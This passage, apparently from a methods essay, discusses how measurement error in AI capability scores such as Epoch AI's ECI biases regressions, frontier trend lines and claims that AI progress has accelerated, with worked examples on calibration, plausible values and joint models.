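| Correlation-preserving scores | Benchmark results for several abilities | No |

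An analyst could calibrate the ECI by fitting a line to the scores over time and shrinking each score towards it. If true abilities varied around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points, GPT-5.1's score would keep 98% of its distance from the line, Claude Fable 5's 87%, and StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B's 15%.

The published intervals probably overstate the noise that these corrections should remove. They include error that the models' scores share, and an error that shifts all the scores equally adds nothing to the variance between models. The right amount to subtract is the average error variance minus the average covariance between two models' errors, but Epoch AI does not publish the covariances.

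Suppose a quarter of the noise variance of 0.25 in the running example comes from a shift shared by all the scores. Subtracting the full 0.25 would then make the capability slope 7% too high in a simple regression, and 38% too high with release date as a second predictor. An analyst could estimate the error covariances directly by rerunning the measurement model with Epoch AI's public code, which *a benchmark is a sensor* uses to plot the precision of individual benchmarks.

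Small samples make the correction unstable too. Suppose 13 models have scores with a variance of 12.8 and an average squared standard error of 3.8. The estimated variance of true ability is 9.0, so an analyst would multiply an attenuated slope by 12.8 / 9.0 = 1.42. But a variance estimated from 13 normally distributed values has a standard error of about 41%. The multiplier would be 2.0 if the observed variance were one standard error lower, and 1.27 if it were one standard error higher.

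Geneticists have met the same problem. *Assessing the suitability of summary data for two-sample Mendelian randomization analyses* reports that SIMEX was more dependable than dividing a slope by the estimated reliability, which gave unstable results because that estimate was sometimes close to zero even when the true reliability was high.

Both SIMEX and regression calibration can use an assumed noise variance, as *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* points out. An analyst with only the published ECI figures can therefore repeat the correction with variances from zero up to the one the intervals imply, and report how much the slope changes.

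## Do repeated draws or a single joint model solve the problem?

The corrections in the previous section start with one score per AI model and adjust the regression afterwards. Two other approaches avoid treating any single score as the truth. An analyst can run the second-stage model on several random draws of each AI model's ability, or fit the measurement model and the second-stage model together without first computing a score for each AI model.

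### Plausible values

Large educational surveys have used repeated draws since the 1980s. A survey needs enough questions to cover a subject, but each student has time for only some of them. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, by von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy, describes a typical design in which each student answers two of six 45-minute blocks. This leaves individual abilities quite uncertain, but the surveys report only on groups. AI benchmark data have a similar pattern of gaps, but people also use AI scores to rank individual models.

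Mislevy (1985), in *Inferences About Latent Populations From Complex Samples*, treated ability as missing data and represented it by a probability distribution instead of a single value. Six years later, Mislevy (1991), in *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples*, applied Donald Rubin's method of multiple imputation, which fills each gap in a dataset several times with random draws. The draws of ability are called plausible values. For AI models, the procedure would be:

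1. Draw one ability for every model from its posterior distribution.
2. Fit the second-stage model to these draws as if they were true abilities.
3. Repeat both steps until there are K sets of results. Surveys commonly use five.
4. Average the K estimates, and combine their variances by Rubin's rules.

The rule for the variance is

total variance = W + (1 + 1/K) × B

W is the average squared standard error from the K regressions. B is the variance of the K estimates, which measures how much the estimate varies because the abilities are uncertain. The factor 1 + 1/K allows for the limited number of draws.

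Suppose five sets of draws give trends of 12.0, 14.5, 13.0, 15.0 and 13.0 points a year, each with a standard error of 1.5. The combined estimate is their mean, 13.5. The within-set variance W is 2.25 and the between-set variance B is 1.5, so the total variance is 2.25 + 1.2 × 1.5 = 4.05. The standard error is therefore 2.0, compared with the 1.5 an analyst would report from only one set of draws.

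Averaging each model's draws before running the regression produces scores that vary too little across the population, because the average of many draws is the posterior mean, a shrunken score. Von Davier and colleagues illustrate this with 20 simulated basketball players who each take ten free throws. The standard deviation of the players' long-run success rates is 9.5 percentage points. For their observed rates it is 17.6, because ten throws involve a lot of luck, and for their posterior means it is only 5.0. Two sets of plausible values have standard deviations of 10.1 and 10.0, close to the true 9.5.

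This match depends on the prior. *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* (2016) shows that the draws recover the true distribution of ability if the prior matches the population. With any other prior, the draws approach that distribution as the number of questions grows. Most AI models have few benchmark results, so the prior can matter a lot.

### Conditioning on the later variables

For a regression, the draws also need the right relationship to the other variables. Take the running example, where true ability has variance 1, the noise u has variance 0.25, and an outcome y has slope β on ability. An analyst who ignores y has a posterior mean of 0.8 times the unshrunken score and a posterior variance of 0.2. With all variables measured from their means, each plausible value is therefore

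draw = 0.8(θ + u) + r

where r is new random noise with variance 0.2. The draws have a variance of 0.8² × 1.25 + 0.2 = 1, which is correct. But their covariance with y is only 0.8β, because r is unrelated to y, so the slope is 0.8β. The shrunken scores themselves would have given β in this regression. The extra noise restores the right variance to the predictor and, in doing so, brings back the attenuation.

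The solution is to condition the draws on y, which means using y as evidence about ability alongside the benchmark results. If β and the residual variance of y are both 1, the correct draws are

draw = 0.67(θ + u) + 0.17y + r

where r now has variance 0.17. Since y has a variance of 2, the covariance of the draws with y is 0.67 + 0.17 × 2 = 1. The variance of the draws is also 1, so the slope is 1, as it should be.

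The predictor now contains the outcome, y, with a weight that the analyst estimates from the data. If capability were unrelated to y, that weight and the slope would both be close to zero in a large sample, so including y does not make the analysis circular.

The regression coefficients used to make the draws are uncertain, so each set of draws should use a different plausible set of coefficients. If the scatter of true ability around a trend line and the noise in the scores both have variance 0.25, holding the coefficients fixed would make the combined standard error 13% too small, even with many draws.

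Conditioning matters just as much when ability is the outcome. Von Davier and colleagues simulated 4,000 students in two socio-economic groups, whose true average abilities differed by 1.40. The table shows their results for a test in which each student answered eight questions.

| Method | Uses the student's group | Estimated gap | Standard deviation within the higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| True abilities | – | 1.40 | 0.72 |
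| Maximum likelihood (Warm's version) | No | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Posterior mean | No | 1.11 | 0.66 |
| Posterior mean | Yes | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| Plausible values, averaged for each student first | Yes | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Plausible values, analysed separately | Yes | 1.35 | 0.69 |

Posterior means that ignore the group understate the gap by 21%. Taking the group into account nearly removes that bias, but only the separately analysed plausible values also come close to the true spread within the group. The maximum-likelihood scores understate the gap by 9%. In theory they should be roughly unbiased when used as outcomes, but that theory is a poor approximation with only eight questions.

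Survey agencies condition their draws on many background variables because they can't know in advance what other researchers will study. Anyone publishing plausible values for AI capability would have the same problem. Draws conditioned on release date and training compute would suit a study of trends over time, but they would bias the estimated effect of capability on price toward zero. Zhu, for example, made draws from benchmark scores alone, without prices, which reduced the estimated effect of capability on price to a median of 0.61 times its plug-in value.

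### Resampling the published ECI intervals

An analyst who has only the published ECI values might try to include their uncertainty by drawing each score at random from its interval and repeating the regression. The ECI uses a flat prior, so each draw is roughly the unshrunken score plus new noise with the same variance as the original error:

draw = θ + u + r

In the running example, u and r each have variance 0.25. The draws have a variance of 1.5 and a covariance of β with the outcome, so the slope is β / 1.5 ≈ 0.67β. Using the published scores directly gives 0.80β. Resampling makes the bias worse because the draws contain the measurement noise twice, and more draws only estimate the wrong slope more precisely. SIMEX also adds noise, but it does so to extrapolate back to zero noise.

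Resampling lowers the estimated slope only slightly if the models differ widely in true ability. With a standard error of 1.9 ECI points and a standard deviation of 15 points in true ability, resampling would lower the slope from 0.98 to 0.97 of its true value. If that standard deviation were 3 points, the slope would fall from 0.70 to 0.54 of its true value.

The next table compares four kinds of draws in the running example. In the middle two columns, capability predicts y, and release date has no direct effect on it. Capability and release date have a correlation of 0.88, and γ is the slope of capability on release date.

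| Draws | Capability as the only predictor | Capability slope with release date as a second predictor | Capability as outcome, date as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.67β | 0.31β | γ |
| Prior centred on one global mean | 0.80β | 0.36β | 0.80γ |
| Prior centred on the mean for the release date | 0.88β | 0.47β | γ |
| Conditioned on release date and y | β | β | γ |

When capability is the outcome, flat-prior draws leave the slope unbiased because neither the score noise nor the noise added by the draws is related to release date. However, Rubin's rules would make the interval too wide. If true ability has variance σ² around the line and the score noise has variance v, the correct slope variance is proportional to σ² + v. The regressions on the draws have a residual variance of σ² + 2v, and the differences between draws add another v, for a total of σ² + 3v. When σ² and v are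 equal, the standard error is 1.41 times the correct one. For a trend with independent errors, ordinary regression on the published scores is simpler and better.

When the ECI is a predictor, the analyst can make better draws by shrinking each published score towards the ability predicted from the outcome and the other predictors, then adding random noise with the posterior variance. Regression calibration shrinks scores in the same way but leaves the outcome out of the prediction. Making the draws this way assumes that the intervals are roughly symmetric and the errors are independent.

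### Drawing each model separately

Sampling each model's interval separately also loses the error that the scores share. In a joint posterior draw, all the abilities depend on the same benchmark difficulties and slopes, but separate sampling treats their errors as independent.

For instance, suppose 13 models came out at equal intervals over two years. Each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Errors in the benchmark parameters also tilt the whole trend by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point a year. Across joint draws, the fitted slope would have a standard deviation of 1.20 points a year. If the analyst drew each model's score separately from an interval of the right width, the errors from the tilt would mostly cancel, and the standard deviation would be only 0.76.

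When two models took the same tests, separate draws can overstate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores. If each score's error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Separate draws treat the errors as independent and would give 2.8 points.

Joint draws from a rerun of the ECI's measurement model would preserve the error that the scores share, but they would still be based on a flat prior. Epoch AI makes no assumptions about how capability relates to release date, organisation or compute, so a regression that uses capability as a predictor would need further conditioning.

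### Fitting both stages at once

In one-stage estimation, the analyst writes down a single model for the benchmark results and the second-stage relationship. If release date affects capability and capability affects price, each AI model contributes this quantity to the likelihood:

∫ p(benchmark results | θ) × p(θ | release date) × p(price | θ) dθ

The first term comes from the measurement model and the other two from the second stage. The integral averages over every possible ability, weighting each by how well it fits all the evidence, so an AI model with few results contributes less information. Properly conditioned plausible values approximate the same calculation with a limited number of draws.

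Liu and colleagues call one-stage maximum likelihood the "gold standard". Its estimates are unbiased, normally distributed and efficient in large samples if the whole statistical model is correct and certain regularity conditions hold. The integral also includes each AI model's measurement noise, and the slope's standard error reflects uncertainty in the benchmark parameters because they are fitted together with the slope.

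The difficulties with one-stage estimation are mostly practical. Liu and colleagues note that fitting can fail to converge in small and medium samples, or can return impossible values such as negative variances. With several latent abilities, the integral may have no exact solution, and standard software may not support the model an analyst wants. Some public datasets also contain only the finished scores. These problems could easily rule out one-stage estimation when the sample is a few dozen frontier models.

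### A joint model of size and ability

*AI Cartography* applies one-stage estimation to a much larger dataset, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked openly available language models. The study uses 4,281 models submitted by 13 March 2025 and their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. The full dataset has almost 88 million answers, so the researchers worked with 500 small samples of questions.

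In the measurement part, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general ability and a second ability specific to the benchmark. In the second-stage part, each ability depends on the logarithm of the model's parameter count, the type of model and post-training, and who submitted it. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

The table shows the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size, in units of each latent ability. It also shows slope reliability (the study's term), which differs from score reliability.

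| Ability | Slope | Slope reliability |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH (varied hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

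Larger models have higher general ability, and they do better on MMLU-Pro than their general ability alone would suggest. For the other specific abilities, the effect of size is small and depends heavily on the questions sampled.

Slope reliability is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and its variance across samples of questions. For general ability, a value of 0.97 implies that the slope varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The table of results has no standard errors or confidence intervals, and slope reliability cannot replace them because it doesn't measure how the slope would change with another set of models. The paper also takes a high value as a sign that the slope is stable across the people and organisations that submitted models. But its published code gives each contributor a separate intercept, not a separate slope, so it doesn't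 directly test whether the slope differs between contributors.

The abstract contrasts 0.97 with a slope reliability of 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. That comparison does not show how much the joint model helps, because the lower figure comes from a different statistical model and reflects how the effect of size varies between benchmarks, model architectures, contributors and types of post-training. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the two measures are not directly interchangeable.

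They also compare scores from the joint model with scores from the measurement model alone. General ability rises more steeply with size in the joint scores, which they attribute to controlling for contributors and post-training. Shrinkage probably explains part of the difference, because the measurement model alone shrinks scores without regard to size, while the joint model shrinks them towards the fitted relationship with size.

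However, joint scores also lie too close to the fitted line. In the trend example where true scatter and score noise both have variance 0.25, an ordinary regression on the joint scores would give the right slope but only half the correct standard error. The same problem probably affects the paper's 95% bands around lines fitted to its joint scores. An analyst should take the slope and its uncertainty from the joint model rather than from a further regression on its scores.

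Even a precise slope would not show what happens when a developer makes the same model larger, because the data are observational and larger models may differ in training data and methods that the leaderboard does not record. The models submitted to this leaderboard are also not representative of all language models.

### When the second stage changes what ability means

In a joint model, the outcome acts like an extra benchmark. Suppose the outcome in the running example is price, with a slope and residual variance of 1. The strength of evidence from a noisy measurement is one divided by its variance, which is 4 for the benchmark results combined and 1 for price. Price therefore supplies a fifth of the measured evidence about each model's capability. If the residual variance were 0.25, price would count as much as all the benchmarks combined.

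This is harmless if the second-stage model is right. But if prices also reflect brand or serving costs, the joint model may attribute some of that variation to capability. It may also change the benchmark parameters. For example, if price mainly follows coding skill, the model can fit better by giving the coding benchmarks steeper slopes, which makes the latent ability more like coding skill. The coefficient on "capability" then no longer describes what the analyst set out to study. Psychometricians call this interpretational confounding.

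A researcher who replaced price with revenue or user ratings would get slightly different ability scores each time, even with identical benchmark results, and could not compare the coefficients directly. Joint models also pose a problem for public rankings. In the one used by *AI Cartography*, two models that give identical answers can receive different scores because one is larger. The study found a rank correlation of 0.86 between its general-ability scores and the original leaderboard, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Model size and the other added variables may explain only part of this reshuffling, because the study also separated general from benchmark-specific ability.

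A joint model that assumes a trend can bias later tests of that trend. Suppose the model assumes that ability rises in a straight line over time, but progress has accelerated. If a new AI system's true ability is 4 points above the line, and the joint model gives equal weight to the line and the system's benchmark results, the system's score will on average be only 2 points above the line. A test for acceleration that uses these scores would understate the change.

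The assumption of steady progress can also affect the scale itself. When few AI models have results on both old and new benchmarks, the data provide little information about how far apart the two groups of benchmarks are in difficulty, and a statistical model that makes this assumption will tend to produce difficulty estimates that make progress look steady. The Policy Lab's four-axis index already includes an assumption about release order, while the ECI does not use release dates, so the ECI is safer for testing whether a trend has changed.

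An analyst who suspects acceleration can instead fit two joint models, one with a straight trend and one that allows a bend, and compare how well they fit the benchmark results. This avoids testing an assumption about the trend on scores that were estimated using that assumption. The comparison still relies on the benchmarks that connect the two periods, and if they connect them only weakly, both models may fit about equally well.

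*AI Cartography* partly addresses the problem of changed meaning by fitting its model with and without the second-stage variables and comparing the likelihoods, to check that these variables improve the fit without distorting the measurement structure. However, the joint model could fit better precisely because it has redefined the ability, so a better fit does not rule out distortion. Comparing the difficulties and slopes of the same questions in the two fits would be a more direct check.

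Kuha and Bakk's two-step method estimates the measurement model first and then fixes its parameters, so the second step can't change them. It avoids attenuation because the second step still averages over each AI model's possible abilities instead of using a single score. Liu and colleagues point out that working in stages also matches normal practice in psychology, where researchers calibrate and validate a test before using it to study relationships. Zhu does something similar within the measurement model, estimating the parameters of ten anchor benchmarks first and holding them fixed while fitting the other benchmarks.

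Fixed parameters can still be wrong, and as Zhu acknowledges, any defects in the anchors spread to the rest of the scale. The second-stage standard error also needs the correction for first-stage uncertainty, which the analyst can make by simulation, using joint draws from the measurement model. For each draw, the analyst would discard the abilities, keep the benchmark difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and fit the second stage directly to the benchmark results. The analyst would then combine the estimates using Rubin's rules.

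For an ECI regression, this procedure would avoid attenuation, account for the error that scores share, and prevent price or release date from changing what the capability score measures. It would require the original benchmark results and a new run of the measurement model. It would also rely on that model's assumptions that one ability is enough to explain the benchmark results and that the remaining errors are independent across benchmarks.

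## How does score error affect frontier trends and claims of acceleration?

A frontier trend uses capability scores both to select the record-setting models and to fit a line to them, so score error can change which models the line includes and how high it is. A claim that progress has accelerated compares two such lines, and the earlier line usually depends on a few old models with imprecise scores.

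### Published estimates of the speed-up

Three analyses have found that the frontier rose about twice as fast after some point in 2024 as before it.

| Analysis | Frontier data | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, line with one bend | From 2023 to 2025 | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, line with one bend | 17 models, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 |
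| Epoch AI, two separate lines | 10 earlier and 13 reasoning models, March 2023 to June 2026 | 6.4 points | 14.2 points | 2.2 |

Epoch AI rounds the last pair of rates to 6 and 14. The decimals come from the values along its published lines.

The intervals around these rates cover different errors. Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to the whole period and got a slope of 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67). When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted everything 100 times, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of benchmarks alone can therefore move the slope across a range almost as wide as the published interval, although that range depends on how many benchmarks they dropped each time. Adding models from before 2023 lowered the slope to 0.42 (0.37 to 0.46), and this interval barely overlaps the original one. A single line that starts earlier should be flatter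 if progress sped up, but neither the original interval nor the new one accounts for the choice of start date.

Epoch AI bootstrapped its line with one bend by repeatedly resampling its 149 models with replacement, picking the record-setters again and refitting the line. The 90% intervals were 6 to 11 points a year before the bend, 13 to 18 after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. Every model kept its original score. Any given record-setter is missing from about 37% of such resamples, and a model with a lower score may then take its place, but the resampled frontier can never rise above the original. This bootstrap therefore cannot show whether the record-setters' scores are too high.

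For its September 2026 lines, Epoch AI computes each rate's slope in 500 resampled versions of the ECI and uses the 5th to 95th percentiles as the 90% interval. This interval includes shared score error but not the scatter of true ability around the line. If every score were exact, all 500 slopes would be identical and the interval would have no width, even though 13 models would still not lie exactly on a line.

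The standard errors from an ordinary regression on the central scores reflect that scatter and the independent score noise, but not shared error. They are about 0.6 points a year for the slope of the reasoning line and 1.2 for the earlier line, which gives 90% intervals of 13.1 to 15.3 and 4.2 to 8.6. The two slopes differ by about six standard errors, so independent noise is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain.

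Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is a first check on the September trend line. Extended to mid-November 2026, the line reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The new score is at the upper edge of that interval, but this is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again, because about one record-setting model in twenty should score above the upper limit even if the trend has not changed, and because the new score comes from the later, Bayesian measurement model.

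### Why record-setters tend to have lucky scores

Suppose two models have equal true ability and independent score errors. The one with the higher score has had the better luck, so an analyst who keeps only the higher score tends to keep a positive error. The same thing happens on a frontier. A new model joins only if

true lead over the record-holder + its own error − the record-holder's error > 0

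Models with a large positive error pass this test more often, so the average error of those that pass is above zero. If both errors are normal with standard deviation s, and the new model's true lead is g, then

average error of a new record-setter = (s / √2) × φ(z) / Φ(z), with z = g / (s√2)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. The table gives the formula's results for two standard errors from the September 2026 data, about 1.0 for OpenAI's o3 and 1.9 for Claude Fable 5.

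| True lead over the record-holder (ECI points) | Average error if standard errors are 1.0 | Average error if standard errors are 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Selection matters most when the scores are noisy and the models are close together. The table assumes that the record-holder's error averages zero. If error inflated the record-holder's score, the next record-setter needs a larger positive error to pass it. However, the published intervals include shared error, which moves competing models' scores together and has little effect on which is highest.

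A constant bias in scores doesn't change a trend's slope. If every record-setting model's score is 0.5 points too high, the whole line moves up by 0.5. The slope changes only if the bias grows or shrinks over time. On the reasoning frontier, consecutive records are about 2 points apart, and the standard errors rise from about 1.0 in early 2025 to 1.9 in mid-2026. If the bias grew steadily from 0.1 points at the start of the line to 0.5 at the end, the slope would be about 0.2 points a year too steep, an error of less than 2%.

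The earlier frontier is more exposed to selection bias, because its records are only about 1.3 points apart and most of its standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.8. Epoch AI starts this line with GPT-4, which had no record to beat. If the nine later models' scores were 0.8 points too high on average, the slope would be about 0.35 points a year too steep. Correcting both slopes for selection would raise their ratio from 2.2 to 2.3, so selection alone would make the speed-up look slightly smaller than it was.

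One model's lucky score can also keep a better model off the frontier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 about six weeks after Claude Fable 5, and Opus 5 scored 0.9 points lower. If the two errors are independent, the published intervals imply a 37% chance that Opus 5 is the more capable model, but it is not on the frontier.

An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the models without looking at their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of preparing the data:

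- models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- the same daily series, with values between records filled in along a straight line

The numbered releases are selected by name, so a lucky score does not help a model to be included. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions, which is good evidence that selection by score did not create the acceleration. The last version also addresses the problem that more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

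Another remedy is to split the benchmarks, using one half to pick the record-setting models and the other half to score them. Luck on the first half would not carry over to the second if the errors were independent. With only about seven results per model, though, both sets of scores would be very noisy.

### How one old model can change the ratio

GPT-4 has more influence on the earlier line than any other model, because nearly a year separates it from the next record-setter. Each point added to its score lowers the line's slope by 0.44 points a year, as long as the same models stay on the frontier. But its 90% interval is wide enough to change which models are on the frontier. The table shows the results of moving GPT-4's score to each end of the interval, leaving all other scores as published, and picking the record-setters again.

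| GPT-4's score | Models on the earlier frontier | Earlier slope (points a year) | Ratio of reasoning slope to earlier slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.8 | 12 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 126.2 (published) | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 130.1 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

At the lower score, two later versions of GPT-4 also set records. At the higher score, four models from the first half of 2024 no longer set records, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which falls short by less than 0.1 points.

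In a full refit, the other scores would move too. GPT-4 probably shares many benchmarks with the models that followed it, so some of its error would also appear in their scores and have less effect on the slope. The table therefore probably exaggerates the uncertainty from this source. Even so, the exact ratio deserves little weight, because changing one model's score can move it from well below 2 to above 4. The frontier still rises faster in the later period in every case in the table.

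The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version. Either the update made the model worse at these benchmarks or at least one of the two scores is substantially wrong. If the March score is too high, the earlier slope is too shallow and the published ratio is too large.

Epoch AI's line with one bend depends on even older models. In its dataset, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6, with an interval that extends 14.4 points below and 3.5 above. Epoch AI advises caution with point estimates for models from before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out would not substantially change its conclusions.

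### What the anchors do to a slope

The ECI's two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, came out 413 days apart, so the average rate between them is

20 points / 413 days × 365.25 = 17.7 points a year

No benchmark result can change this number. It would stay the same if every future model's lead over GPT-5 doubled. A refit that found a much smaller raw gap between the two anchors wouldn't change it either, because the conversion would rescale that gap to 20 points.

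A jump separates the two fitted lines, so neither has a slope of 17.7. On the September 2026 lines, the earlier trend accounts for 1.5 of the 20 points, the jump to the first reasoning models for 4.7, and the reasoning trend for 12.8. The remaining point is mainly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly below its line.

An error in either anchor's raw ability multiplies all slopes by the same factor. For example, if the benchmarks overstated GPT-5's ability by 1 point, the conversion would shrink a 21-point gap to 20. Slopes of 14.2 and 6.4 would become 13.5 and 6.1, but their ratio would still be 2.2. Epoch AI therefore treats absolute slopes on the ECI as meaningless, and interprets only relative changes in slope as signs of faster or slower progress.

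The ratio of the two slopes is unaffected only by errors that stretch the whole scale evenly. If overestimated benchmark difficulties exaggerated every gain above 150 by 10% but left lower scores correct, the true reasoning slope would be about 13.5 instead of 14.2, and the ratio would be 2.1. The acceleration would disappear entirely if a point gained on the reasoning line represented only 0.45 times as much real progress as a point on the earlier line.

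A claim of acceleration depends on which score gaps count as equal. On the ECI, the logistic curve determines this, but the data do not single out that curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out results about as well. The two shapes give different distances between models whose results are close to a benchmark's floor or ceiling, so an analyst could check a claimed acceleration by repeating the whole analysis with both.

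### Did progress jump or bend?

Dating the bend in the trend is harder than detecting it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fit best, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the interval ended.

The same puzzle appears in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a fitted bend puts the start of faster progress in February or March 2024, many months before o1-preview. Epoch AI applied its own method to time horizons and found a 40% speed-up that began in October 2024. These estimates use the same measure but differ by more than half a year, which suggests that the data don't determine the date precisely.

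The shape of the fitted line may explain much of why the acceleration is dated so early. A continuous line with one bend cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain followed by a faster rise, the best continuous line would turn upwards before the gain to reach the new level in time. Epoch AI's two September 2026 lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models were released, and the reasoning line, if extended backwards, would meet the earlier line in early February 2024. An analyst who forced the two lines to join would expect a bend around then, even if nothing had changed until September 2024.

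However, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also objects that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. The ECI gives this objection some support. Among non-reasoning models, the frontier rose only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. But the slow first year depends on GPT-4's score, and the gain that year would have been 5.7 points if the score were at the bottom of its interval.

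Epoch AI's statistical comparison favoured a line with a bend over a straight line. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was 43.6 with the bend and 48.8 without it, an evidence ratio of 13.5. With only 17 frontier models, the usual small-sample correction reduces that ratio to about 4. Even the corrected ratio counts the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, although the analysis searched thousands of dates for the best one.

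In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the first part of each dataset, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured how well each curve predicted scores over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate.

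Epoch AI used unweighted least squares in this test, so a model with a wide interval on its score counted as much as a precisely measured one. Independent noise in the later scores makes every curve's predictions look worse and the curves harder to tell apart, but it does not favour an accelerating curve, as an error that inflated recent scores together would. The early scores also come from a measurement model fitted partly to the later results, which makes the test easier than forecasting at the time would have been.

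The three metrics all lean towards programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. A fourth index, built from the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's restrictions, such as a limit of five attempts and no external tools, differ from the conditions that recent training has targeted. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which gives it little power to detect a change.

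### How often does an acceleration test give a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data in which they knew the truth:

1. They made true capability rise by about 0.55 units a year, then speed up on a chosen date. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original rate.
2. They spread models evenly over the period, in one example 600 models over ten years, and created 30 benchmarks.
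3. They gave each model results on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only results within certain bounds, such as 5% to 95%.
4. They estimated capability scores from those results, picked out the frontier and fitted a line with one bend at an unknown date.
5. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor.

The method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. Of the factors tested, noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

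The method also raised many false alarms. It detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of artificial datasets that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only 1 / 0.38 = 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. A positive result would then raise a prior 20% chance of an acceleration to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend the method as a monitoring tool for flagging cases to investigate further.

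Short periods after the bend are one likely reason for the false alarms. Suppose five frontier models are released at equal intervals over three months, and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, the paper's example value. The fitted slope then has a standard error of 0.25 units a year, nearly half the size of the trend. With twice the scatter and no change in the underlying rate, the fitted slope is at least twice the true slope about 14% of the time. Searching for the best date for the bend raises that chance further.

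The false-alarm rate on real data could well be higher than the simulation's 38%. In the simulation's equations, the noise consists of scatter in the models' true capabilities and in the benchmarks' difficulties, and each model is tested on a random selection of benchmarks. Real models are mostly tested on benchmarks from their own period, so errors in the estimated difficulty of new benchmarks can raise many recent scores together.

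On real data, the method put the bend in spring 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the test did not formally detect an acceleration. Little can be concluded from that result alone, because an estimate of 1.95 is as compatible with a true ratio slightly above 2 as with one slightly below. Including data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to about 1.7. In an overview of the work, Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend, and would need methods designed for that case.

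### Recomputing the frontier in every draw

An analyst can draw all the models' abilities jointly many times, then pick the record-setters and fit the trend separately in each draw, rather than fit one line to one set of scores. A model that holds the record in 60% of the draws then influences the frontier only in those draws. Drawing the abilities jointly also preserves the errors that the scores share.

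For each skill, the Policy Lab's four-axis index finds the highest ability reached by each date in every posterior draw, measures how fast that record rose over an 18-month window, and extends it at the same rate. The date when the extended line reaches a given level of human performance varies between draws, and that variation gives the forecast's interval. The calculation includes only models with fairly precise scores, plus some recent frontier releases that the researchers added by hand.

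The draws still depend on the index's starting assumption that each new release in a model family improves on the one before it, and by more after a longer gap. The data can outweigh this assumption, but a new model with few results will get a score close to what the assumption implies. Part of the recent rate of progress in the index may therefore come from this assumption, which makes the index poorly suited to judging whether progress has accelerated.

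The two solutions from the Policy Lab's ten runs also give different forecasts. The frontier models have the same positions in both, but the human performance levels differ.

| Skill | Six of the ten runs | The other four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Frontier has probably passed average humans; reaches domain experts by spring 2027 | Frontier still below average humans |
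| Long tasks ("agentic capabilities") | Frontier passes committees of domain experts by mid-2027 | Frontier soon passes every human level |

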